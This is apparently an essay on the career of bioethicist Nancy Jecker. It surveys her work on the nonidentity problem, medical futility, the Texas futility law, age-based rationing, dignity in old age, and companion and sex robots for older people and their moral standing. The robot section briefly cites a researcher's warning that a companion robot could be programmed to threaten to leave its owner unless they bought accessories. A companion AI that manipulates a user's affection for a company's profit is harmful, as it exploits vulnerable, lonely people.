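# Nancy S. Jecker: a bioethicist's career, from medical futility and ageing to robots and AI

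## Who is Nancy Jecker, and how did her career develop?

Nancy S. Jecker is a philosopher who has taught bioethics at the University of Washington School of Medicine in Seattle since 1988. Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health policy and the life sciences. Her views on AI are of interest because bioethicists have argued for decades about which patients count morally and what others owe them, and people now ask similar questions about robots.

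Jecker became known in the 1990s for work on medical futility (the claim that a treatment cannot give a patient a worthwhile benefit, so doctors need not offer it) and on fairness between old and young. Since about 2019 she has also written about care robots, AI companions and the possibility of AI wiping out humanity. She has published over 200 articles and five books, according to her University of Washington faculty page, *Nancy S. Jecker, PhD*. She wrote the newest book, *What is a Person?* (2025), with the Ghanaian philosopher Caesar Atuire.

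### A philosopher in a medical school

Jecker's degrees are all in philosophy. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists a BA and an MA from Stanford, both in 1982, then an MA (1984) and a PhD (1986) from the University of Washington. After a year on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship at the University of Maryland, she returned to the University of Washington in 1988 as an assistant professor in the medical school. She became an associate professor in 1993 and a full professor in 1998. She has held adjunct posts in philosophy and law throughout, and one in global health since 2019.

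Her department, now called Bioethics and Humanities, was the Department of Medical History and Ethics in 1988. Its chair from 1987 to 1999 was Albert Jonsen, a former Jesuit priest and one of the founders of bioethics, who had helped write the Belmont Report, the American statement of principles for research on human subjects. Jecker made her entire rise to full professor under Jonsen, and they wrote together on futility and other subjects.

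Jecker sat on the ethics committee of Seattle's veterans' hospital until 1993, and then on the one at the university's medical center. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, she worked on the committee that wrote the policy for treating infected patients. Lawyers in several western states have hired her as an expert witness. Her first arguments started from people who had not been born, but this practical experience may be why so many of her later ones start from a particular patient.

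### Can an act wrong someone who would not exist without it?

The four earliest articles on Jecker's CV, from 1987 and 1988, concern people whose existence depends on somebody else's choice. Their background is the nonidentity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit had made famous. Many choices change who will be alive later, so an act can look bad for future people and yet be, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, "bad for" no one, because those people would never have lived without it.

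In *The Extended Nonidentity Problem* (1988), Jecker works through a case close to one of Parfit's. A woman is taking a medication that will give her child terrible birth defects and a life barely worth living if she conceives now. If she stops the medication and waits three months, she will almost certainly have a healthy child, but she does not wait. Most people feel that she should have waited for her child's sake, but the healthy child would have been a different child. The one she had is no worse off than it would otherwise have been, since its only alternative was never to exist. Appealing to the child's rights seems to raise the same problem. If the child has a right to a minimally decent start in life, honouring that right would have meant no life at all, so the child would presumably rather not exercise it.

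Jecker defends rights by way of a broken promise. Jones owes Smith a large sum and, for no good reason, never pays. Had he paid, Smith would have bought a Lamborghini with faulty brakes and died in it. Smith is better off because of the breach; he may be glad of it, and may even announce afterwards that he waives his right to the money. Jecker argues that Jones acted wrongly all the same:

- Being better off does not settle the matter. Surgery on a patient who has refused it violates a right even if the surgery helps, because having a right includes having a right to choose badly.
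- Gladness does not settle it either. Someone who missed a doomed flight because of an assault may be thankful, and still has a claim against the attacker.
- A waiver works only forwards. It releases Jones from paying in future and leaves untouched what he did while the right was in force.

She concludes that the nonidentity problem fails to undermine obligations that rest on rights, whether the right-holder is alive now or comes later.

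The step from Smith to the child is the weak point in Jecker's argument. Jones could have kept his promise to Smith, but nobody could have given that particular child a healthy start, and the only way to avoid violating its right was not to have that child. A right that somebody ignored seems different from a right that no one could have fulfilled, but Jecker extends her argument from the first to the second in a short paragraph. She is more open about another gap, which is that she cannot explain why an act is wrong when it seems wrong for reasons unrelated to rights. She also notes that philosophers disagree on whether people who do not yet exist can have rights.

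The paper's more original half is the "extension" in its title, where Jecker shows that the same reasoning applies to people who are already alive. In one case, an employer turns down the best candidate for a job because he is black, and the white man who gets the job dies in a plane crash on a business trip. The rejected candidate would have died if he had been hired, so by Parfit's reasoning the discrimination did not make him worse off. In a second case, nobody dies. Politicians bribe their colleagues to store nuclear waste at an unsafe site, and thirty years later a leak gives a thousand people a terrible but nonfatal disease. With a safe site, their lives would have gone differently, with other friends, projects and perhaps characters. Jecker suggests that, looking back, they might prefer the life they had, disease included, to a healthier one in which they would hardly recognise themselves.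 If the reasoning would excuse bribery and racial discrimination, there is more reason to distrust it when it excuses harm to the unborn.

Jecker's 1988 article built on two papers she published in 1987. In its notes, she describes one as a search for the basis on which courts could compensate plaintiffs in "wrongful life" suits, in which a disabled child claims damages for having been born, and the other as a rebuttal of Parfit's specific argument against rights. Alan Mattlage, whom Jecker thanks for criticism of a draft, published a response directly after her article in *Auslegung*, Vol. 14 No. 2 (1988). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still ranks the problem among the most challenging in population ethics.

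### Strict persons and social persons

Whether an act can wrong a being depends on whether it has moral status, meaning that it counts morally in its own right and others can owe it something directly. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* repeats an example from the philosopher Mary Anne Warren. If you go on holiday and the friend minding your house sells your stove and refrigerator, the friend has wronged you but not the stove. Warren contrasts this with the case of a pet pig left in the friend's care, because the friend could wrong the pig as well as you.

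Moral status can come in degrees, and a being with a high degree of it is usually called a "person". Santa Clara University's *ethics and personhood* explains that persons normally have strong rights, legal protection and a higher standing than other living things. In this debate, "person" does not mean "human being". Warren's list of the traits most central to personhood starts with consciousness, which some humans lack and some non-humans may have.

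In 1990 Jecker turned to the patients whom such lists leave out, in an article titled "The Moral Status of Patients Who Are Not Strict Persons". Jecker (1990), in *Anencephalic infants and special relationships*, discussed the hardest example at more length. Anencephalic infants lack the top of the skull and most or all of the cerebral hemispheres. Most are stillborn, and the others usually die within hours or days. They cannot feel pain, but they do not meet the definition of brain death because the brain stem still works. Their hearts and kidneys could go to other children, but getting usable organs generally means treating the dying infant in ways that do not benefit the infant.

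Doctors at Loma Linda University Medical Center had drawn up a protocol for this. They would put the infant on a respirator only once its heart and lungs failed. If an outside neurologist confirmed brain death within twenty-four hours, the infant would become a donor. Otherwise, the doctors would withdraw the respirator and let the infant die. The protocol avoids taking organs from the living, but it is still open to an objection from Immanuel Kant's ethics, which forbids treating a person merely as a means to somebody else's good.

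Jecker's answer distinguishes two senses of "person". Someone is a person in the strict sense because of inner features such as reason and self-consciousness. A person in the social sense has moral status "by virtue of the place they have in the lives of others", as a friend, a patient or somebody's child, or as a member of a family, a nation or a species. Jecker took the term for this social sense from the bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt, who had used it for beings that merit no concern in their own right but receive it because the practice is useful. She widened the idea and gave it more than one justification. She argued that people already treat impaired newborns as persons, and that doing so supports sympathy and care for fragile life. She also held that the birth of such a child is a human tragedy, while the birth of a healthy guinea pig with a comparable mental life is not. In her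 view, the infants' human appearance also rightly prompts a moral response.

One objection is that this respect leads to deaths, since other children need the organs. Jecker replies that few organs are involved. Prenatal tests already detected 90 to 100 per cent of cases in the second trimester, many of the organs were malformed, and only about a quarter of all organ referrals found a recipient. Another objection, which she associates with the philosopher Peter Singer, is that morality should treat those close to us and everyone else impartially. She says in a footnote that she is not convinced impartiality forbids special concern.

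Her conclusion about the protocol follows from the social idea. An anencephalic infant has no aims of its own, so others must construct them, as they do for a healthy baby by guessing at its future. The closest basis they have is the parents' aims. If the parents deeply want to help another sick child, taking the organs serves an end the infant can be thought to share, so the infant is not used as a mere means. The infant is used that way if the doctor acts only for the recipient or only for research.

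The account leaves almost the whole decision to the parents, which is troubling unless they are devoted. It is also unclear whether social personhood amounts to moral status on Warren's test. Jecker writes at one point that wrong may be done to "the social role these infants symbolically occupy", but wronging a role, or the people who care about it, is different from wronging the infant. Still, the paper contains an early form of what philosophers call a relational account, which grounds moral status in a being's relationships as well as, or instead of, its inner properties. Jecker returned to that idea thirty years later, when she wrote about robots.

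### Hong Kong, Tokyo, Johannesburg

Until 2017 every visiting post on Jecker's CV was in the United States. Her work abroad began with lectures in Belfast, Hong Kong and Beijing in 2015, Singapore in 2016, and Kyoto and Tokyo in the spring of 2017. She spoke mostly on her established subjects, what societies owe the old compared with the young and when doctors may stop treatment. She then held visiting professorships at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the University of Johannesburg, both from 2017, and at the National University of Singapore in 2018. She spent the summer of 2018 at the University of Tokyo on a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. She won the fellowship again for 2020/21 and, according to the University of Washington, for 2025/26.

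Jecker found new cases in these places. In Singapore she spoke at a nursing home and to a group that supports migrant workers, and later in 2018 she published with J. J.-L. Chin on justice in "global care chains", in which women leave their own families to look after other people's. In Japan she and Eriko Miwa asked what the living owe the newly dead, drawing on findings from workers in "corpse hotels", which store bodies before the funeral. In June 2019 she gave a keynote in Hong Kong on "carebots" for the elderly.

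Jecker's work on ageing also took her to Africa. In April 2018 she lectured in Johannesburg on African and Western ideas of dignity and spoke at a public hospital in Soweto on dignity in later life. A Rockefeller fellowship then supported her project on duties to care-dependent old people, which used South Africa as a case study. In 2020 she published an article on how African thinkers connect a person's moral standing with age. The Fulbright program, which sends American scholars abroad, selected her for South Africa in 2021/22. By then she had African co-authors, and the Covid-19 pandemic had given her another subject to write about.

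### Vaccines and the presidency

Jecker's first papers with Atuire came out in 2021. "Out of Africa" proposed allocating COVID-19 vaccines on the basis of solidarity, and "What's Yours is Ours" called on the World Trade Organization to waive the intellectual property rules that protected vaccine makers. A third joint article examined three cases in African bioethics. With Zohar Lederman, Jecker argued that wealthy countries should delay booster shots while much of the world waited for a first dose. In a 2022 subtitle, she called sharing vaccines "A Duty of Justice, Not Charity". Withholding what justice requires wrongs the people who go without, whereas withholding charity may wrong nobody. Newspapers from Seattle to São Paulo covered this work. Also in 2022, Jecker and Atuire published two papers with Martin Ajei on the moral status of social robots.

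Jecker joined the International Association of Bioethics, which runs the field's world congress, in 2016. She joined its board in 2019 and was its president from 2022 to 2024. A dispute arose during her term over holding the congress in Qatar. In 2023, she and Vardit Ravitsky wrote about the ethics of that choice. With Ravitsky, Atuire and others, she also proposed principles for making international conferences "Anti-Discriminatory, Global, and Inclusive". These aims can conflict, because an association that wants to meet in every region will sometimes meet under governments whose laws discriminate.

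Her presidential address, also published in 2023, described five lessons from Africa: ubuntu (a family of sub-Saharan ideas according to which one becomes a person through good relationships with others), solidarity, dignity, kinship and humility. In 2024, she wrote about AI and human extinction with Atuire, Ravitsky and Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who had all worked with her on the conference principles.

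## What did Jecker argue about futile treatment and fairness between old and young?

In 1990, two years after joining the medical school, Jecker published the article she became known for, *Medical Futility: Its Meaning and Ethical Implications*. Her co-authors were Jonsen, her department chair, and Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician at the University of California, San Diego. They wrote about a kind of dispute that intensive care had made common. For example, a 56-year-old woman is dying of lung cancer that has spread. She is on a ventilator and cannot say what she wants. Her family hopes for a miracle and asks the doctors to restart her heart if it stops. The doctors think that resuscitation might break her ribs and would at best return her to the same condition. The question is whether they must do it because the family asks.

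Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen answered that doctors need not provide futile treatment, and they proposed two tests for it:

- **Quantitative:** a treatment is futile if it has been useless in the last 100 cases, judging by the doctors' own experience, their colleagues' or published data.
- **Qualitative:** a treatment is futile if it merely preserves permanent unconsciousness or cannot end a patient's total dependence on intensive care.

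Jecker and her two co-authors considered a treatment futile if it failed either test. Ordinary decision analysis multiplies the chance of success by the value of the outcome, so a very good outcome can make up for a tiny chance. They rejected that reasoning. They also held that doctors who withhold a futile treatment should act together with colleagues but do not need the family's consent. They did not consider comfort care ever to be futile.

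### The last 100 cases

A treatment can fail 100 times in a row and still work occasionally. If it works 3 per cent of the time, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.97 to the power 100, or about 5 per cent. So after 100 failures, a doctor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 3 per cent, but not that it is below 1 per cent. A treatment that works 1 per cent of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of failing 100 times in a row, and ruling out that rate with the same confidence takes about 300 failures.

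Schneiderman defended the number before the President's Council on Bioethics, a federal advisory panel, according to the council's *Meeting Transcript* (2008). He said somebody has to pick a number, because "zero survivors" means little unless we know how many patients doctors tried to save. He also likened the rule to the p-value of 0.01 that researchers use in clinical trials. The comparison is loose, because a p-value measures how surprising a result would be if the treatment did nothing, while the rule concerns how often the treatment works.

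Schneiderman's example was more persuasive. Rubenfeld and Crawford, two researchers at the University of Washington, had looked back at 398 bone marrow transplant patients who went on a ventilator with several organs failing, and found that none survived. Schneiderman pointed out that if the doctors had stopped after 100, they would have spared nearly 300 people a brutal death. But he already knew that the later patients had all died. After the first 100 deaths, the survival rate could still have been 3 per cent, which would have meant about nine survivors among the next 298 patients. Doctors cannot decide from statistics alone whether a chance of saving nine people justifies putting the other 289 through such a death.

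### Effects and benefits

The qualitative test distinguishes an effect on the body from a benefit to the patient. A feeding tube can keep a permanently unconscious person alive for decades, but the authors denied that this effect is a benefit, because the patient will never be able to appreciate it. This fits what Jecker wrote in the same year about infants who will never be conscious. A permanently unconscious patient can deserve respect as somebody's child or wife without benefiting from a ventilator.

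Patients who are awake but cannot leave intensive care are a harder case. Schneiderman told the President's Council on Bioethics that this part of the test came from Plato's *Republic*, where the legendary physician Asclepius declines to prolong lives wholly taken up with illness. Plato also counts neglect of work against such a life, so the passage is an awkward model for a rule about very sick people. The 1990 article included a safeguard that care is not futile if it lets a patient pursue any life goals, however limited. The authors had in mind people in nursing homes and people with severe disabilities.

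They later widened the test to count treatment as futile if the patient could never leave an acute-care hospital, even if the patient was well enough to leave intensive care. Schneiderman explained that many studies of outcomes use discharge from hospital as their measure. That is convenient for research, but it is a weak reason for telling a conscious patient that staying alive in a hospital ward is no benefit, since that patient, unlike an unconscious one, may well disagree.

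### Whose values?

Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader made the best-known objection in *The Problem with Futility* (1992). They argued that "futile" sounds like a technical finding but often conceals a judgement about which goals are worth pursuing and which odds are worth taking. If a family wants one more week and a ventilator can provide it, the treatment works by the family's standard. A letter in the correspondence that followed, *Futility as a Criterion in Limiting Treatment* (Solomon, Lewis and colleagues), endorsed their claim that futility's "promise of objectivity can rarely be fulfilled". Some critics would use the word only for treatment that cannot achieve its physical effect, such as resuscitating someone who has no blood left to pump.

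Schneiderman and Jecker expanded their case into a book, *Wrong Medicine* (1995), and with Jonsen they answered their critics in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 1996. Their side had a good reply to the narrow definition, which was that counting a heartbeat as success, whether or not it helps the patient, is also a value judgement. Doctors also routinely refuse requests without controversy. Surgeons turn down patients they consider inoperable, and a bodybuilder has no right to steroids. The authors did not present their own definition as value-free, but they thought reasonable people could agree on it.

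There is some evidence that hospitals did. People from 39 hospitals took part in a California conference that Schneiderman ran with Alexander Capron, a law professor who opposed the concept. Most of the hospitals had independently written similar definitions, and almost all the policies agreed that doctors need not keep permanently unconscious patients alive. This shows that the people who write hospital policies share certain values, but it is weaker evidence that patients share them.

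*The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments*, a 2026 article on trauma care, describes much looser thresholds than no successes in 100, such as a 90 or 95 per cent likelihood of death. At 90 per cent, one patient in ten would live. The critics are right here that doctors can use evidence to estimate the odds, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off.

Professional bodies have mostly accepted the authors' conclusion but not their definition. Under the American Medical Association's *Medically ineffective interventions* (2022), physicians need not provide care that cannot reasonably be expected to achieve its clinical benefit or the agreed goals. It also states that no single definition of futility fits every case.

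In *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement* (Bosslet, Pope and colleagues, 2015), five critical-care societies went further and reserved "futile" for treatment that cannot achieve its physical goal. The societies said doctors should call a treatment "potentially inappropriate" if it has some chance of doing what the patient wants but they see ethical reasons against it. Disputes that discussion cannot settle should go through a hospital review, a search for another willing provider and an opportunity for outside review.

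The joint statement had given only examples of what the new term covered, so the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions* (2016) defined it. Under this definition, intensive care is generally inappropriate if the patient has no reasonable prospect of surviving outside an acute-care hospital, or of recovering enough brain function to perceive the benefits of treatment. Apart from the name, this is nearly the same as the qualitative test that Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen had been defending.

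In *The abuse of futility* (2017), Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen objected to replacing "futile" with "inappropriate", which they called too vague for decisions about life and death. They noted that the definition of death also lacks universal agreement, yet medicine carries on. They also thought that the word "futility" makes it plain that people die and that medicine has limits, which helps doctors turn to comfort care. Defenders of the joint statement replied that a fixed definition shuts out the people whose values are in dispute, and that doctors and families should work out an answer together. Even so, a co-author of the statement agreed that the main argument of the 1990 article still seems right to many clinicians.

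The definition is strongest for patients who will never be conscious again. For patients who are awake, or who have a small chance of recovery, it gives doctors' values more authority than the arguments for it support. In those cases a fair procedure, such as the one Texas already had, matters more than a definition.

### The Texas law

The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 lets a hospital stop life-sustaining treatment against a family's wishes if its ethics committee agrees with the doctor and nobody else will take the patient. Kapottos and Youngner explain in *The Texas Advanced Directive Law* that the legislators deliberately left futility undefined and relied on this procedure instead. The two writers thought the law seemed to work constructively in the cases that reached review, though they criticised how it was applied.

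*Medical Futility* (Truog, 2009) discusses the first case under the Act, which involved a baby named Sun Hudson. Sun's mother insisted on continued intensive care. The doctors considered further care futile, and the hospital's bioethics committee agreed. The hospital paid for an independent lawyer for the mother, and the case went to court. In March 2005, nearly six months after the birth, a judge found that no other provider would take Sun. The hospital withdrew the ventilator, and the baby died.

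Jecker defended the Texas law in a 2015 commentary, "Futility and Fairness: A Defense of the Texas Advance Directive Law". Her support is understandable, since the Act accepts that a doctor's duty to treat has limits and gives families a hearing before anyone acts on those limits. Pope (2016), in *Texas Advance Directives Act*, also found it a commendable attempt to balance speed and fairness, but "too lopsided". The imbalance is clear, because the committee that reviews the doctor's decision belongs to the doctor's own hospital. Fine, in *Futility, the multiorganization policy statement, and the Schneiderman response*, nevertheless urged other states to adopt similar procedures.

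Texas has since given families more protection. The changes in the Texas Legislature's *TX HB3162* (2023) took effect on 1 September 2023.

| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Patients covered | Included those able to decide for themselves | Only those who cannot decide or communicate |
| Notice before the committee meets | 48 hours | Seven days |
| Treatment while the hospital looks for a transfer | 10 days | 25 days |
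| Judgements about quality of life | No rule | Forbidden |

The family may now bring a lawyer to the meeting. The hospital must sometimes perform a tracheostomy or insert a feeding tube if that would make another facility more likely to accept the patient. A court can extend the 25 days only if there is a reasonable expectation of finding a willing provider.

The ban on judging quality of life is hard to reconcile with Jecker's definition, under which care of a permanently unconscious patient is futile precisely because such a life holds no benefit for the patient. The Texas Legislature does let committees consider whether treatment prolongs dying, causes severe pain that its benefits do not outweigh, makes other life-threatening problems worse, departs from the prevailing standard of care or goes against the patient's documented wishes. But someone who is permanently unconscious feels no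 pain and may not be dying. If the patient left no instructions, a committee that wants to stop treatment will probably have to appeal to the standard of care. Whether it can do so depends on what doctors generally do, so the profession's values would still influence the decision.

### Spreading care over a lifetime

Jecker and Schneiderman distinguished futility from rationing in *Futility and Rationing* (1992). A futile treatment does the patient no good, whatever it costs. Rationing means withholding a treatment that would do the patient good, so that others can have the resources. They wanted doctors to judge futility patient by patient and society to settle rationing through general policies. The distinction matters particularly to old people, because a doctor who calls an 85-year-old's operation futile may really mean that it is not worth the money.

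In the 1980s some philosophers argued openly for rationing by age. Daniel Callahan proposed in *Setting Limits* (1987) that public programmes should stop paying to extend life once people had lived out a natural lifespan. Norman Daniels offered a more systematic argument in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988). He observed that, unlike with race or sex, everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so a rule that favours the young over the old can treat people equally over their whole lives.

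Daniels's test is to imagine a prudent planner with a fixed budget of care for one whole life. The planner does not know how old they are now and must live with the plan at every age. Suppose that, of every 100 people, 20 will need an expensive operation at 40 and another 20 at 80, and that they will die without it. The budget covers 20 operations. A successful operation gives a 40-year-old 40 more years on average and an 80-year-old five.

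If a lottery treats half of each group, the gain is 10 × 40 + 10 × 5 = 450 years. If everyone aged 40 gets the operation and nobody aged 80 does, the gain is 20 × 40 = 800 years. The planner, who may turn out to be either patient, would choose the age limit. On this view, the limit doesn't sacrifice one group for another, because each person has moved care from the end of life to the middle. The argument works less well for someone who is already 80 when the rule begins, because that person is denied the operation and never had the rule's protection at 40.

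Jecker's *Age-Based Rationing and Women* (1991) challenged the idea that rationing treatment by age is neutral. Women live longer than men on average, so a cut-off late in life denies treatment to more women. Many have also nursed a husband through his last illness and have no one at home to do the same for them.

In the numerical example, suppose that half of the 40-year-olds and 12 of the 20 patients aged 80 are women. The age limit turns away 12 women and eight men. Yet women as a group gain 400 years under it, compared with 230 under the lottery, because the operations go to younger women as well as younger men. The age limit does burden older women more than older men, but that alone does not make women worse off over their lives. Jecker's objection is stronger against a cut-off that only saves public money, since younger women then get nothing in return.

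Jecker later objected to Daniels's method itself in *Justice between Age Groups: An Objection to the Prudential Lifespan Approach* (2013). She drew on a criticism that philosophers of disability had made of social contract theories, which derive justice from the terms that rational people would accept for their own advantage. People with severe cognitive disabilities cannot take part in such a bargain, so their claims tend to be considered last or left out. Jecker argued that the same problem arises with Daniels's planner.

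A planner who spreads resources over a normal life will give most to the years in which they add the most opportunity. Years of advanced dementia will seem a poor use of resources, and someone disabled from birth may never have the normal life that the plan assumes. Daniels could answer that a prudent person would insure against dementia and disability. But insurance protects people only as far as the planner finds it worth buying, and Jecker wanted a guarantee that did not depend on that calculation.

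### New values for old age

The guarantee she favoured comes from the capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which holds that justice concerns what people can do and be, not only their income or satisfaction. In *Ending Midlife Bias* (2020), Jecker used it to argue that respecting people's dignity requires reasonable efforts to keep their central capabilities above a minimum level. These capabilities include being healthy, controlling what happens to one's body, feeling and expressing emotion, and having close relationships. A care home that keeps a resident with dementia clean and fed but never lets her go outside or see her friends could fail this standard, even if she does not complain.

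Jecker uses the term "midlife bias" for treating the values of middle age, chiefly autonomy (the freedom to run one's own life), as the standard for every stage of life. By that standard, an old person who needs help with washing seems to be failing. In her view, care and trust matter most in childhood, when people depend on others, and autonomy becomes prominent as they grow independent. Dignity should become central later, as the risk of illness and disability rises.

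Dementia care is one example of the disagreement. Suppose a woman of fifty signs an instruction refusing antibiotics if she develops dementia. At eighty she no longer remembers signing it, enjoys music and visitors, and catches pneumonia. Someone who puts autonomy first will be inclined to follow the instruction, while someone who asks what she can still do and enjoy has a reason to treat her. In 2017 Jecker lectured on what she called "the someone else problem" in planning for dementia, and she later wrote about the capability approach to dementia care. In 2022 she also used the idea of dignity to argue against mandatory retirement.

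The bioethicists Ruth Macklin and Dena Davis discussed the book with Jecker at a critics' session in October 2020. In her 2003 editorial "Dignity Is a Useless Concept", Macklin had argued that dignity means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. Jecker can answer that charge, because on her account one can check whether a nursing home supports its residents' health and friendships. But a critic could reply that the account rests entirely on the capabilities, and that the word "dignity" adds little.

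Linking values to stages of life is riskier. Many eighty-year-olds value their independence above everything, and a disabled thirty-year-old may need the support that Jecker associates with old age. If people's values change because they come to depend on others, age is only a rough guide to when that happens. Only the minimum she sets withstands this objection, namely that people should not lose their claim to health, bodily control and company because they have become old. Company is often the hardest of these to provide, and by 2020 Jecker was asking whether robots could help.

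## How did Jecker come to write about robots, and can a robot be a person?

Jecker came to write about robots through her work on old age. *No shame here* (2020), which Culverwell wrote after interviewing her, reports that she began thinking about them while researching *Ending Midlife Bias*. She wrote a chapter for the book on "carebots", which help people get out of bed, eat, dress and bathe. That led her to "friendbots", which also keep people company, and then to sex robots.

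In the University of Washington's *Could robots for sex, friendship improve our aging society?* (2020), Jecker said she began working on robotics when she recognised that the workforce caring for dependent old people was shrinking. Her work on global care chains had also made her critical of how agencies, families and governments treat the migrant women who often fill the gap. These women may leave families behind or have their wages withheld, which cannot happen to a robot.

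According to Jecker's CV, she gave two talks on the subject in Hong Kong in June 2019, the keynote on carebots and "Digisexualities for Older Adults", so her work on robots already included sex before the pandemic. She had also planned to speak in Xi'an in March 2020 on sociable robots as a response to loneliness. Covid-19 postponed that talk but made its subject more urgent. In June 2020 she proposed robots to the World Congress of Bioethics as a remedy for isolation during outbreaks, and her article "You've Got a Friend in Me" appeared the same year. Also in June, she submitted *Nothing to be ashamed of* (2020), on sex robots for older people with disabilities, to the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which published it in November.

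### Company as a matter of justice

Jecker (2021), in *Sociable Robots for Later Life*, makes the case for all three kinds of robot through invented patients:

- Adolfo, 94, lives in an Italian village and cannot safely bathe or dress himself. His daughter used to help but has taken a job. He might want a carebot.
- Li Wei, 81, is a widower in Hong Kong whose daughter rarely has time to visit. A friendbot could play cards with him and sing slightly off key to make him laugh.
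- Antonio, 68, has plenty of friends, but his wife is disabled and no longer wants sex. He does, and he also wants to be loyal to her. Jecker suggests a sexbot.

The argument for sex robots starts from the minimum of central capabilities that Jecker had defended in *Ending Midlife Bias*. Well-designed robots could one day help old people who have no other way of reaching that minimum, so societies may have to make reasonable efforts to provide the robots. Jecker links sex to health, identity and closeness, and does not treat pleasure as the main point. In *Pride or shame?*, a blog post on the sex robot paper, Jecker (2020) wrote that the alternative for some people is celibacy, not human intimacy.

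People may have alternatives to robots. A society that could buy Li Wei a friendbot could perhaps pay someone to visit him. Jecker replies that ageing countries will not have enough workers, but this is more convincing for daily washing and lifting than for a few hours of conversation a week. Her argument is weaker still for Antonio, whose capability for affection she lists as at risk even though he has been married for thirty-nine years and has a strong circle of friends.

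Critics also say that robot companions deceive people. Jecker answers that someone can enjoy a robot without imagining that it is conscious, and that having something to look forward to may matter more to some people than the truth. The first answer does not apply to people with dementia who cannot tell a robot from a conscious being. Andria Bianchi raised the case of cognitive impairment in a commentary on the sex robot paper.

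A related objection is that a friendbot would be a false friend because it cannot wish anyone well. Jecker points to other valuable relationships in which one side gives little or nothing in return, such as that between a carer and an unconscious patient. She thinks it hardly matters whether friendbots are really friends. If one helps Li Wei to feel affection, play and laugh, its inner state is "beside the point".

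This answer fits poorly with the capability approach, which looks beyond how satisfied people feel. Jecker defines affiliation as being able to live for and in relation to others. If there is no one there to relate to, Li Wei may feel affiliation without having it. Her case for carebots avoids this problem because a robot can actually lift Adolfo out of bed.

In *Sex robots for older adults with disabilities*, Jecker (2021) replied to four commentators, including Tom Sorell, who had objected that young and able-bodied people may mind going without sex more than old people do. Jecker acknowledged that people can lose sexual function at any age. But if a minimum of sexual capability is a matter of dignity, it is hard to see why a lonely 25-year-old would have a weaker claim.

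The commercial risk is more serious. GeekWire's *Are sex robots just what the doctor ordered for the over-65 set?* (2020) cites the researcher Christian Wagner, who warned that a company could program a robot to threaten to leave its owner unless they bought it a new accessory. Jecker recognises that a company might design a carebot to keep its user dependent, and proposes regulating carebots as medical equipment. But it is harder for a regulator to test whether a robot exploits people's affection than whether it drops them.

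### What companion robots do now

Robert Sparrow agreed with Jecker that old people should not be ashamed of wanting sex. But in *Sex robot fantasies* (2021), he objected to the claim that societies must provide sex robots, because he thought she exaggerated what the robots could offer. Later research on companion robots gives his objection some support.

The most encouraging review, *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025), pooled 19 studies of 1,083 older people and found that social robots reduced loneliness. Some of the studies had no control group, but those that did showed larger effects. The robots helped people in institutions more than people in their own homes, so the review gives weaker support to Jecker's argument about Li Wei, who lives alone in a flat.

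Randomised trials are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found no significant effect on loneliness, but it pooled only three trials with 190 people. The trials' results varied so much that the pooled estimate is compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm.

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised studies with 2,476 participants, including children and old people. They pooled results for seven outcomes, including depression, agitation and quality of life, but not for loneliness. Only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly, and that finding usually disappeared when they left out a single study. They concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use, and that robots should add to human care instead of replacing it. The studies date from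 2015 to 2024 and used devices such as PARO, a robotic seal, so they provide little evidence about robots that could converse as well as current chatbots.

Robots could also reduce the human contact people already have. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, reviewed 248 publications and found that the hoped-for benefits included social connection, while the feared harms included social isolation. One fear is that carers will withdraw once a machine is available. Jecker's argument is about future robots, so these concerns don't refute it. But a duty to provide friendbots depends on their working, and the current evidence supports testing them more than it supports entitling people to them.

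### Can anyone wrong a robot?

In these papers, Jecker asked what robots could do for people, and in "Can We Wrong a Robot?" (2021) she turned to what people might owe to robots. The University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says* (2021) gives the example of someone in a bad mood who kicks a robotic pet down the stairs. Jecker thinks this can wrong the robot, even if it isn't conscious.

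Jecker traces the Western habit of seeing robots as mere tools partly to religions that place humans above the rest of creation. She contrasts this view with Shinto, the Japanese tradition in which spirits inhabit all things, and with the reverence of Nepal's Sherpa people for the Himalayas. She argues that people may come to value their relationships with social robots highly, and that this may itself justify treating the robots with respect.

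That gives people a reason not to kick the robot, but it does not show that kicking it wrongs the robot. Someone who smashes a wedding ring may damage a valued relationship without wronging the ring. To move from respect to the claim that a robot can be wronged, Jecker needed to explain how relationships could give a robot moral status of its own.

### Klara and Adam

Jecker drew on African philosophy to consider whether a robot could be a person. She wrote *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2022) with Atuire and Martin Ajei of the University of Ghana. They noted that Western thinkers had often defined persons by intellect and self-control, and had used that definition to exclude women, non-white people and people with cognitive disabilities. They also cited a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines in which no African country was represented independently.

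Ubuntu, as they describe it, holds that human beings achieve personhood gradually, as they join a community, and that they should live in harmony with others and care for them. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people generally become more fully persons as they grow older. According to the philosopher Kwame Gyekye, calling someone a person among the Akan of Ghana can mean that he is generous, humble and respectful.

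The three authors apply this standard to robots from two novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is the artificial friend of Josie, a sick girl. Josie's mother is having a replica of her daughter made so that Klara can take Josie's place if she dies. Klara decides that this would have failed, because what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her. The authors agree that Klara could not have become Josie, but argue that she is a person in her own right. She is a loyal friend, grows close to the family and uses her intelligence to understand the people around her.

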